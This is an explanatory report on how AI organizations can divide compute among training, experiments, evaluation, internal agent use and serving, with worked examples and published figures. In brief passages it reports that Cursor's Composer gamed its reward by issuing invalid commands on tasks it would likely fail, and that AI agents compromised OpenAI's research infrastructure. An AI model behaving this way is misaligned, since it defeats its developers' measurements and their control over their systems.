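# Separating training, inference and experimentation compute in AI organizations' accounts

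## What AI organizations spend compute on, and why the split matters

Organizations that develop artificial intelligence use large numbers of specialized chips to train new models, try out research ideas, test what they have built and answer customers. The work these chips do is usually called compute. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. A compute split divides such a total among its uses.

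Dividing compute by purpose is hard because the same chips often do several jobs in one day. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses all the machines in its online service for customers' requests during the day. At night, when demand falls, it moves some of them to research and training, according to the company's own description, reprinted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, also schedules training around peak hours to save money, according to one unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

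Suppose a company rents 1,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, or $48,000 a day. All of them answer customers for 14 hours a day. For the other 10 hours, 600 chips work on a new model and 400 keep answering customers. Measured by time used, the new model accounts for 6,000 of the day's 24,000 chip-hours, or $12,000. But if the 600 chips spent five of those 10 hours only running the current model to generate training data for the new one, they were neither updating a model nor answering customers, and it is unclear whether that time counts as training. And if the company rented 1,000 chips only because daytime demand required them, one could argue that nearly all the cost should be assigned to serving customers and very little to training, which used spare chips at night. The bill doesn't show how to divide the cost in either case, so someone has to choose a rule.

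### From training to serving

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a program feeds text to the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. Inference means running the model without changing its parameters. Given some text, the model predicts one token at a time until the answer is complete.

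Pretraining is the first stage of a model's development and usually the largest. The model learns to predict tokens across a broad range of text. Post-training continues to train the same model, and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever scored well. Developers then evaluate the model for ability and safety. If they release it, they begin serving it, which means running inference for customers and other outside users.

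Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. That began to change around September 2024, when new techniques for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, made extra post-training far more worthwhile.

AI organizations also do a good deal of work before the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data (training data that a model writes), testing ideas before the company commits to them, and training whole models that are never released.

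Nearly every one of these stages involves inference. Models run inference when they are being evaluated, writing synthetic data or helping employees with code. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, calls reinforcement learning "basically inference within a sandbox with a reward function" in an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Inference is therefore a much wider category than serving customers, and treating the two as equal means counting a good part of model development as serving.

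### Two rules for counting operations

The compute a job needs depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes. It is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with decimals. Running a model takes about 2 FLOPs per active parameter for each token, and training takes about 6. Both figures go back at least to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still uses them as the usual convention.

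The 2 comes from the forward pass, in which the model turns its input into a prediction. Inference requires only this pass. Nearly all of the work is multiplying by large tables of parameters, and each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token.

Training adds a backward pass, which starts from the error in the prediction and works back through the model's layers. At each layer, the program computes how the error would change with each parameter, to determine how to adjust it. It also computes how the error would change with the layer's inputs, because the calculation for the preceding layer uses that result. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that each of these calculations is a multiplication of the same size as the one in the forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes 4 operations per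 parameter per token, and the two passes together take 6.

The word "active" matters because many models are mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative blocks of parameters and send each token through only a few of them. The compute such a model needs per token depends on the number of parameters it uses, not the total it stores.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and uses 10 billion of them for each token. Its developer trains it on 1 trillion tokens, and customers later run 3 trillion tokens through it, counting both input and output.

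- Training: 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10²² FLOP.
- Serving: 2 × 10 billion × 3 trillion = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

A model's total inference compute equals the compute used to train it once it has processed three times as many tokens during inference as during training, regardless of the model's size.

The balance between training and inference is also partly a design choice. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) adds the compute for both and looks for the model that reaches a given quality with the lowest total. In one example, a developer plans a model of 13 billion parameters and expects customers to use 2 trillion tokens. A model of 7 billion parameters can match its quality if it trains on more data. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the smaller model saves 2.4 × 10²² FLOP on inference. The net saving is 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of the total, so the additional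 training must use about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP. The smaller model therefore uses less compute overall, and a larger share of it goes to training. However, the developer has to choose the model's size before training, when it can only guess at demand.

The largest omission from both rules is attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the text. The computation it needs per token grows with the length of the text. According to How To Scale Your Model, in a model whose internal vectors hold about 8,000 numbers, attention takes as much computation as everything else once a training text reaches about 64,000 tokens. In smaller models, this happens at shorter lengths. Training programs also tend to discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them during the backward pass, which adds operations that the factor of 6 does not include. The rules are good enough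 to divide a budget at ordinary text lengths, but they can greatly underestimate the compute used on very long documents.

### Operations, chip-hours and money

A compute split can be measured in FLOP, chip-hours or money. A chip-hour is one chip occupied for one hour, whether or not it is busy throughout. The same work can make up a different share of the total in each unit.

Chips never run at top speed for long, and their utilization, the fraction of top speed they reach, differs between jobs. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning, because it involves inference, which uses chips less fully. Experiments also have low utilization, since chips sit idle between runs, during debugging and after failed jobs. Chip prices also vary by generation and contract.

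We can illustrate the effect by adding hypothetical values to the example above. The chips have a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to the one in Denain and Wu's calculations. Training reaches 30% of that speed and serving reaches 10%. The training chips cost $3 an hour, because they need fast connections to each other, and the serving chips cost $1.50.

| Unit | Training | Serving | Training's share |
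|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 6 × 10²² | 6 × 10²² | 50% |
| Chip-hours | about 56,000 | about 167,000 | 25% |
| Money | about $167,000 | $250,000 | 40% |

All the shares in the last column are correct. FLOP counts suit questions about the size of a training run, since they don't depend on whose chips did the work or how efficiently they ran. Chip-hours show how much capacity one use took from the others, which is what managers argue about when chips are scarce. Investors care about how much money went to each use. Errors arise when someone applies a share in one unit to a total in another, for example by multiplying a company's spending by its training share in FLOP.

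### Who needs the split

Investors want to know how much a company earns from serving its models before it pays to develop the next one. Compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to the share prospectus cited by Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Investors can't calculate the margin on serving from these figures because the $5.6 billion also covers model development. If half of it went to serving customers, 76% of revenue was left after paying for that compute, but if four fifths did, only 61% was left.

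Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the Dwarkesh Podcast a toy model of the industry that shows why the split matters. A company buys $100 billion of compute a year. Half of it serves customers and supports $150 billion of revenue, and the other half trains models, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. But the company has to order its compute a year or more ahead, so the split depends on later demand. If customers use only $25 billion of that compute, revenue at the same margin is $75 billion and the company loses $25 billion. Training's share rises from 50% to 75%, even though nobody decided to do more research.

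Regulators also need the split, because some AI laws place duties on developers whose training compute passes a threshold in FLOP, and someone has to decide which jobs count towards it. Denain and Wu observe that people who discuss such thresholds often count only the final training run, which leaves out most of the compute used to develop the model.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute and a tenfold increase in the inference compute used for each answer may improve a model by similar amounts. Only the pretraining increase adds to a count of training compute. Training with ten times the compute also normally produces a larger model, which makes every later answer about three times as expensive to produce, while using more inference per answer adds nothing directly to the cost of pretraining.

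Boards, safety agencies and other overseers may ask what share of its compute an organization spends on improving its own AI systems (its self-improvement share). The question has become pressing as AI does more of the work of AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", with AI improving AI. This is a commentator's interpretation, but Rao's account of how the company allocates its chips lends it some support. He said in an interview that Anthropic keeps a minimum of compute for model development even when this makes it harder to serve customers. He also said that the company could bring in billions of dollars by selling the compute behind employees' own use of Claude, but forgoes this money because its models help to build their successors. An overseer would have good reason to count at least some of this use as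 self-improvement, even if an ordinary budget might treat it like office software.

This share would matter even more in an organization run largely by AI systems, because payroll and headcount would reveal little about its priorities and compute would be the main thing left to observe. A rise in the share would still need interpretation. As in Amodei's example, it could come from a shortage of customers as easily as from a decision to speed up research.

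### Defining the numerator

A share of compute can be interpreted only when it is clear which jobs it counts. For example, press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, whose cost the company spread over several years. Epoch AI took "several" to mean two and so counted $2 billion of research for the year, for a total of $6.8 billion. On those figures, training's share was 44% by OpenAI's own label, 74% if research is included, and about 7% if only the final runs of released models count. Epoch AI merged training and research because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly where the company drew the line between them.

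Whether OpenAI's training compute rose or fell from GPT-4.5 to its successor, GPT-5, can depend on whether the term covers only the final training run or also experiments. Epoch AI judges it very likely that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. But developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because the total includes experiments and OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

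## Choosing the categories and the rule for sorting jobs

An organization can avoid confusion like that over OpenAI's 2024 figures by writing down its categories before counting. Nine categories are enough for most purposes. Borderline jobs need the most care, because two people with the same records can sort them differently and produce different splits.

| Category | What it covers | A borderline job, and where it goes |
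|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The first and usually largest stage of training a model for release, on a broad mass of data | A full-size run that the company abandons. It moves to research experiments. |
| Post-training | Later training of the same model, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | "Mid-training" on selected data, between pretraining and fine-tuning. It goes here, because it starts from an existing model. |
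| Data generation | Running models to write, label or filter data for a later training run | Rollouts, the attempts at a task that a model makes during reinforcement learning. They go to post-training, because the same run learns from them. |
| Research experiments | Runs whose aim is to learn something, including trial runs, failed runs and models that never reach release | Trial runs that choose the settings for a final training run. They stay here, even though they help only one model. |
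| Evaluation | Running a model to measure its ability or safety | Tests that compare two trial models within an experiment. They go to research experiments. |
| Internal use | Employees and their AI agents using models for the company's own work | An agent that launches a trial run. The agent's own compute stays here, and the run is a research experiment. |
| Serving to paying users | Answering customers who pay by subscription or by use | Screening customers' requests for misuse. It stays here, as part of the cost of answering. |
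| Serving to free users | Answering other people outside the company | Users who see advertisements instead of paying. They stay here, although they bring in revenue. |
| Idle capacity | Chips that the company pays for but has not assigned to any job | Chips waiting for a failed training run to restart. They belong to the run. |

An abandoned run is hard to classify because its category changes. While the run is under way, the company intends to release the model, so pretraining is the natural label. Once the company gives up, leaving the run under pretraining would make the released models look more expensive than they were, so someone has to correct the records for earlier months.

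How such runs are classified may explain part of the gap between two estimates of the share of OpenAI's 2024 compute that went to training. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of how AI might develop, estimates that 40% went to training runs and only 4% to research experiments. Epoch AI's estimate for training is about 7%, but it covers only the final runs of released or announced models. The 40% includes compute spent on trying to scale up to the next generation of pretraining, whether or not a model came out of it. The forecast describes its figures as a best guess, so some of the gap is probably error.

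Monitoring means running a model, often a cheaper one, to check what other models are doing. It has no row in the table, though there is a case for adding one. AI 2027 lists it separately and assumes that a model about a tenth as expensive checks half of all tokens, which adds 5% to the cost of the jobs it checks. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's own, much higher figure for its new monitoring, though the two percentages may not have the same base. Since monitoring can cover customers' requests, employees' agents and training runs, the simplest treatment is to charge it to the job being checked and tag it so that the company can still add up the total.

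Idle capacity appears only in a split by chip-hours or money. A count in FLOP omits it because an idle chip performs no operations, even though the company still pays for the chip. The amount can be large. In *Sustainable AI*, Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues (2021) assumed that Facebook's AI servers averaged 30% to 60% utilization over their lifetime. Some of the unused capacity was presumably on machines running jobs slowly, which is why the definition above counts a chip as idle only when it has no job.

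### Three ways to sort the same job

Even with a fixed list of categories, people can sort jobs by operation, purpose or destination. Sorting by operation depends on what the chips do, so a job is training if it updates a model and inference if it only runs one. Sorting by purpose depends on why someone ran the job, and sorting by destination depends on where the output ends up.

| Job | By operation | By purpose | By destination |
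|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | Training | Pretraining | Pretraining if the company releases the model, research experiments if it doesn't |
| Synthetic data job | Inference | Data generation | Training of whichever model learns from the data |
| Safety test | Inference | Evaluation | Evaluation if the results go into a report, post-training if the answers become training examples |
| Coding agent used by researchers | Inference | Internal use | Depends on the code: an experiment, a training run or a product |
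| Customer chat later used for training | Inference | Serving | Both serving and post-training |

Only the pretraining run can count as training under all three rules. Sorted by operation, the other four jobs are all inference, although three of them help to develop models and the customer chat ends up doing so too.

The differences can change the calculated share of compute that a company used to develop its models. Suppose the five jobs took 100 chip-hours: 30 for pretraining, 15 for synthetic data, 5 for safety tests, 10 for coding agents and 40 for customer chats. The company releases the model, trains the next one on all the synthetic data and uses the agents' code in its training software. The safety results go into a report. Chats that took 10 of the 40 chip-hours later become training material.

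- By operation, the share is 30%, because only the pretraining run updated a model.
- By purpose, it is 60%, because the synthetic data, the safety tests and the researchers' agents were all meant to help develop models.
- By destination, it is 65%. The safety tests drop out, since nothing they produced went into a model, and 10 hours of chats come in.

### The case for each rule

The main advantage of sorting jobs by operation is that nobody has to explain what a job is for. An engineer with access to the job's software can see whether it runs a backward pass, and the classification never needs revising. But the rule can't distinguish a trial run from a final training run, or a synthetic data job from a customer chat, because each pair performs the same operations. It also splits a single reinforcement learning run, counting the rollouts as inference and the updates as training. As models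 produce more of the material that trains their successors, this rule will count more and more model development as inference.

Sorting jobs by purpose comes closest to what an overseer wants to know. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the inference a company uses internally, for example for coding and research agents, with the inference it provides to outside customers. If internal use grows faster, AI may be taking over more of the research, but if both grow at the same rate, the company may just be getting bigger. Sorting by operation would hide this difference because both uses count as inference.

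The weakness is that the label depends on the company's stated intent. A researcher can carelessly mislabel a job, and many jobs have two plausible purposes. For instance, a test of whether a model can write dangerous software also shows the developers how well it writes software. Chan and colleagues warn that companies, fearing government intervention, might understate how far they have automated research. Picking the more convenient of two defensible labels would be an easy way to do so.

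Sorting by destination relies less on anyone's claims, because a company can trace which data went into which model. It is also the only one of the three rules that captures customer chats when they become training material. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a case in which this happens continually in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer is the coding model in Cursor, a programming tool. In each cycle of about five hours, Cursor's developers collect billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turn the users' reactions into reward signals, update the model, test it and deploy the new version.

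At Cursor, the destination of a session is clear within hours. A company that stores its chats might not decide what to do with them for a year, and until then a count by destination is incomplete. A destination can also change for reasons unrelated to the job. Cursor's developers at first discarded sessions in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score, so the developers began to include those sessions as negative examples. Such sessions were then used in training, although producing them took the same amount of compute as before.

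Sorting jobs by where their output goes is also difficult when much of the output is discarded. AI 2027 guesses that OpenAI may have generated about 16 tokens with GPT-4o for each one good enough to keep as training data. A rule based strictly on destination would leave fifteen sixteenths of that job without a category. It seems more sensible to classify the whole job by the tokens the company kept, because it generated the rest in order to find them, but this makes purpose part of the rule again.

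Purpose is the best basis for the main category, since it is known when the job starts and lets the company answer the questions people most often ask. Destination works better as an additional label, which the company can fill in later. Operation is a useful check on both. For example, if a job recorded as evaluation runs backward passes for a week, the company should find out why.

### Earlier schemes and what replaced them

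In 2021, Facebook, now Meta, used a method close to sorting by purpose. Wu and colleagues reported that roughly 10% of its AI infrastructure's power capacity was for experimentation, 20% for training and 70% for inference. Power capacity is the electricity supply available to the machines, so these figures measure how much infrastructure each phase had rather than how much energy it used.

The phases followed the development of a model. Researchers tried out ideas during experimentation, and half of their experiments took no more than 1.5 GPU-days (a GPU is the most common type of AI chip). Promising models then moved to the training phase, where engineers trained them on larger and more recent data and often kept adjusting their settings. The median training job took about 3 GPU-days, and one in a hundred took 125 or more. Under the nine categories above, the runs for adjusting settings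 would count as research experiments, so experimentation's share would be more than 10%.

The same paper contains several other splits. For one recommendation model, data processing took 31% of the energy, experimentation and training together took 29%, and inference took 40%. Without data processing, inference's share would be 58%. In the carbon figures, Wu and colleagues count experimentation as part of "offline training", and inference accounts for 65% of the footprint of a translation model but about half for recommendation models. These figures are all consistent with the 70%, but a reader who saw only one of them could get quite a different idea of how Facebook used its machines.

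Google sorted its machine learning work into only two categories, training and inference, essentially by operation. *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) reports that machine learning took 10% to 15% of the company's total energy in 2019, 2020 and 2021, based on one week in April of each year. Inference used three fifths of that energy and training two fifths. Google could tell training runs from inference runs on its AI chips. On ordinary processors it counted only inference, because no significant training ran on those processors alone. The totals included research, development and testing, so experiments were presumably counted as training or inference according to the operations they ran.

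Facebook's 70% for inference is a share of power capacity, divided by stage of development, while Google's 60% is a share of energy, divided by operation. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that Facebook devoted a larger share of its AI compute to inference than Google did.

Neither scheme had a category for models that write training data or for agents that write researchers' code. For companies that mainly develop language models, the most common public split now divides spending between research and development compute and inference compute. Epoch AI puts these at $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion for Anthropic in 2025, which makes the development share about 60%. For two Chinese developers, the same calculation gives 79% at Minimax in the first nine months of 2025 and 95% at Z.ai in the first half of the year. This split shows how heavily such companies invest in new models, but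 it doesn't separate spending on free users from spending on paying ones.

People who study the automation of AI research want more detailed categories. Chan and colleagues list pretraining, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment, all measured in FLOP. AI 2027 has six categories, including synthetic data, which Chan and colleagues do not list separately. Neither list includes idle capacity.

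Writers on energy still often use the older division into training and inference, but they disagree about which is larger. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, says inference is increasingly regarded as the main contributor to AI's operational footprint. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centers and power grids, says inference uses a minority of AI compute energy. That paper defines inference as serving deployed models to users, which would exclude rollouts, synthetic data and safety tests. Sorting jobs by operation would count all of these as inference and raise its share, though it's unclear whether inference would then be the majority.

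### Keeping the count consistent

Each job should have one primary category, so that the shares add up to 100%. Whoever submits the job can record its category at the start, based on the job's purpose. If a job has two purposes, it helps to ask whether the company would have run it without one of them. For example, a company that trains on a customer's chat would have answered the customer anyway, so the chat belongs to serving.

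A second tag can record the other use. In the example of 100 chip-hours, the customer chats would still count as 40 hours of serving, and the 10 hours that produced training material would carry the tag. An overseer could then put model development at 60%, or at 70% with the tagged chats, without counting any hour twice. The tag should cover only work that the company would have done anyway. At Cursor, for example, answering users counts as serving, calculating rewards from their reactions and updating the model count as post-training, and testing the new version counts as evaluation.

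Tags can also record details that the main categories leave out. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers report how much compute goes to experiments that humans designed and coded, and how much to those that AI models designed and coded. Both are research experiments, so a company that tagged them when they started could report the two figures without changing its main categories.

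The company also needs to write down where each category begins and ends and how it sorts borderline jobs. It should state the unit, the period and, though this is easy to forget, whose machines the count covers. For example, OpenAI's reported $1.8 billion for inference in 2024 presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, as Epoch AI points out, so it isn't the cost of all use of those models. Laws and accounting standards may define the categories differently, and a company that keeps detailed job records can make those counts separately.

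Chan and colleagues think the main practical difficulty is categorizing uses of compute, and they suggest that software could help. One classifier would tag jobs as staff submit them to the cluster, and another would tag the logs of internal agents. This would be much faster than asking researchers to fill in forms, but the classifiers would still need written rules, and someone would have to check a sample of their decisions.

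When a company changes the boundary between categories, it should recalculate its past figures under the new rule and publish them beside the old ones. Suppose it reports that post-training took 20% of its compute in one year, including 6% for generating synthetic data. The next year it makes synthetic data a separate category, and reports 18% for post-training and 9% for synthetic data. Under the new rule, post-training rose from 14% to 18%, but without the recalculated figure readers would see a fall from 20% to 18%. If the old records aren't detailed enough to recalculate, the company can at least report the year of the change under both rules, so that readers can see how much of the difference comes from the definition.

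## Research experiments, evaluations and internal use of AI agents

Outsiders know least about the compute used for research experiments, evaluation and internal use. Companies that publish the size of a training run seldom publish how much compute they used to prepare for it. In the most detailed public account, for a family of models called Olmo 3, preparation used more than four times as much compute as the final training runs.

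### What experiments consist of

A developer can't afford to train a full-size model for every idea, so most experiments are small. One common kind uses small models to predict how well a large one will perform. Engineers train several models of increasing size, measure each one's loss (the error in its predictions), fit a curve to the results and extend it to the large model's size. This works because loss tends to fall by a roughly constant proportion each time compute rises tenfold, a pattern that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* made widely known.

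Suppose trial runs of 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP end with losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.43. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 10%, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP should end near 2.43 × 0.9³ = 1.77. The three trial runs together use about 0.1% of the compute of the large run, but the prediction applies to only one choice of data and model design. A developer who repeats the trial runs for 300 such choices uses 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the compute of the large run, before starting it.

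In other experiments, called ablations, researchers remove or alter one component, keep everything else the same and measure the difference. Testing ten yes-or-no choices separately takes 11 runs, including one with no changes, while testing every combination would take 1,024. Researchers therefore mostly test changes one at a time and accept that they may miss some that only work together. They then repeat the promising tests with larger models, because some improvements disappear at larger scale.

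Failed runs also count as experiments, as do runs that produce full-size models too weak to release. A run may fail because a bug corrupts the data, or because the loss suddenly climbs and never recovers. Failed runs use the chips just as heavily as successful ones, and the developer usually learns something from them.

Some experiments test the systems around a model. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on, then restored it under tighter restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), most of the reinforcement learning compute for its Astra-class models over the next two and a half weeks went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. These runs would look like ordinary reinforcement learning in an operations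 log, but they are research experiments by purpose because OpenAI ran them to find out whether the new safeguards worked.

In August, further security restrictions limited where staff could run Astra. The number of chips assigned to Astra-class work fell by 59.2% in a week, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. An account with a single line for reinforcement learning would have shown almost no change, so it helps to tag experiments by model.

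OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the number of experiments is a poor guide to how much compute they use, because one experiment can be thousands of times larger than another.

### When a trial run becomes part of the final run

Developers sometimes keep the result of a trial run, and they then have to reclassify the run's compute. During a run, the training program regularly saves the model's parameters in a file called a checkpoint. Engineers can resume from a checkpoint after a crash or start a different run from it. The simplest rule is that if the released model's training continued from a checkpoint, the compute that produced the checkpoint counts as part of the final run.

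Suppose a trial run takes 100,000 chip-hours and goes well for the first 70,000, but then the loss rises. Engineers return to the checkpoint at 70,000, change the settings, train for another 400,000 chip-hours and release the model. The final run took 470,000 chip-hours, and the trial's last 30,000 remain a research experiment. If the engineers had restarted from scratch with the new settings, all 100,000 would have remained an experiment.

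Engineers may also have to return to an earlier checkpoint while training a model they always meant to release. The compute used for the discarded steps should count as part of the final run, like the time chips spend waiting for a restart, because the company was paying for both to finish that model.

Olmo 3, developed by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is a real case of reuse. The institute publishes unusually full records of how it trained its Olmo models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) describes two fine-tuning runs of the 32-billion-parameter model at different learning rates, a setting that controls how far each update moves the parameters. The runs took 9,015 and 9,055 GPU-hours. Normally a developer would keep the better model and count the other run as an experiment. The Olmo team merged the two models, so both runs count as final. They used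 a tiny share of the whole project's compute, but they show that nobody could have classified the second run correctly when it started.

Several released models may also share early training, so Denain and Wu count a base model's compute only once when a company releases both the base and a fine-tuned version. Similarly, if a company builds this year's model on last year's base, the base's compute is part of the total used to make the model, but it doesn't belong in this year's compute.

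### What developers have measured

The best-known cost table comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, a language model released in December 2024. DeepSeek multiplied the chip-hours of each training stage by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage of DeepSeek-V3 | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
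| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Many news reports in early 2025 presented the $5.6 million as the cost of developing V3. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report had stated that the figure covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Its table therefore has figures for pretraining and post-training but none for research experiments. The $5.6 million is also based on an assumed hourly rental price for the chips, so it doesn't show what DeepSeek spent on its machines.

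Morrison and colleagues report both parts for Olmo 3. The family includes models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each with one version that follows instructions and another that reasons at length. They count searches for good settings, tests of data mixtures, ablations and failed runs as "development". Preference tuning trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The figures below are in thousands of GPU-hours.

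| Stage of Olmo 3 | Final runs | Development | Development's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285 | 2,790 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62 | 2,419 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21 | 278 | 92.9% |
| Preference tuning | 2 | 65 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115 | 1,297 | 91.8% |
| Total | 1,485 | 6,850 | 82.2% |

Development makes up a smaller share of compute in pretraining than in any other stage because the final pretraining runs are so large, but pretraining still uses the most development compute. The final mid-training runs took only 62,000 GPU-hours, while choosing the data and settings for them took nearly 40 times as much. Estimating development compute by applying a single multiplier to each stage's final runs would therefore give a badly wrong figure for mid-training.

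The table covers only the team's main cluster. The team also used 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate synthetic data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer with a different kind of chip. Each Frontier chip contains two processors, which Morrison and colleagues count as separate GPUs. Data generation makes up 37% of the combined GPU-hours, but each Frontier processor drew about 200 watts, while a GPU on the main cluster doing equivalent work drew about 600. Measured by carbon emissions, which in this account are proportional to electricity use, data generation makes up about 17%, development 68% and the final runs 16%. The energy-based shares are probably more informative, since hours on such different chips aren't comparable.

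*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* describes a rise in development's share of total compute from about 50% to 82.2%. The 50% comes from an earlier study of models with up to 13 billion active parameters, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), which also involved Morrison and Strubell. However, that study's abstract puts the impact of development at about 50% of the impact of training, which would make it only a third of the two combined. The two descriptions can't both be right. Depending on which one is, development rose from either about the same amount as final training or half as much, to 4.6 times as much.

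Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the growing number of stages. A project that consists only of pretraining has one major cycle of experiments, while Olmo 3 had at least six. This surely explains part of the increase, but it can't explain all of it, because development took 68.5% of the compute even within Olmo 3's pretraining, well above either reading of the earlier figure. The Olmo team seems to have experimented more within pretraining too, or perhaps recorded its experiments more completely.

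If DeepSeek's experiments had been proportionally as large as Olmo 3's, developing V3 would have taken about 15.6 million GPU-hours, or $31 million at the same price. But the ratio could be very different for a company that reuses the lessons of earlier models or copies what works elsewhere. Olmo 3's ratio does fit Denain and Wu's estimates that final runs made up 10% to 23% of research and development spending at three companies. Those estimates include data generation, so the closest comparison is with Olmo 3's 16%.

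Morrison and colleagues want developers to publish, at a minimum, the cost of final training and how many times larger the development cost was. That would have prevented much of the confusion about V3, but it would still leave out other work. Their table has no rows for evaluation or for employees' use of AI agents, so any compute for these is either included in other rows or missing.

### Where evaluations belong

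The category of a test depends on why the developer wants the result.

Most tests help researchers decide what to do next. For example, a researcher might train two small models on different data, ask both the same questions, and keep the better recipe. This testing counts as part of the research experiment, because without it the researcher would have learned nothing from the training. Similarly, the loss measurements that a training program takes at regular intervals count as part of the training run. If engineers submit separate jobs to test the checkpoints of a final run, those jobs count as evaluation.

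Safety tests before release belong under evaluation because their purpose is to find out, for example, whether the finished model would help someone break into a computer network. Their compute count should include every model that takes part. In an automated test, one model may write harmful requests, the model under test answers them, and a third grades the answers. The first and third models can easily use more compute than the one under test. A separate evaluation category also lets an overseer see whether safety testing is growing as fast as training.

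Checks on live products are harder to classify because customers are involved. An experiment that gives half of the customers one version of a model and half another is part of serving, like screening for misuse, because the company would have had to answer those customers anyway. But if the company copies customers' requests to an unreleased model and never shows anyone the answers, the extra inference is evaluation. Rerunning a benchmark every week to check that the released model hasn't become worse is also evaluation.

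Tests of agents use far more compute than tests with short questions and answers. An agent works in many steps, and the model's input at each step includes the record of all earlier steps. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the final record is 100,000 tokens long, but the total input across all steps is 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens. Software can avoid most of the repeated computation by storing intermediate results for the earlier text, though storing and reading them takes memory and time.

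*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per attempt and $4,400 per model. At those prices, running as many tests on each of 100 checkpoints as the paper ran per model would cost a developer about $440,000, which is a lot for a university but not for a company whose training runs cost tens of millions of dollars.

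Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. If the trend also held for agents, matching the scores from those $40,000 tests would cost about $3,000 a year later. That figure is only a guess, because the five benchmarks in Roodman's study cover math, science and games of skill. Developers may not be spending less on evaluation, since finding out what their newest models can do takes longer tasks and more attempts.

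### Agents that help with research

The newest boundary problem concerns AI agents that work for a company's own staff. By November 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). List prices are what outside customers pay per token when they connect their own software to a company's models. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 per researcher.

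In mid-August 2026, the median researcher's use of coding agents was worth a little over $600 a day, equivalent to $150,000 a year. The $150,000 is an annual rate, not the value of what a researcher used in 2026, because researchers had used coding agents only modestly in January. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted a trend to the value of this use at list prices. Two such doublings would account for the whole rise from $600 to $2,400 a day.

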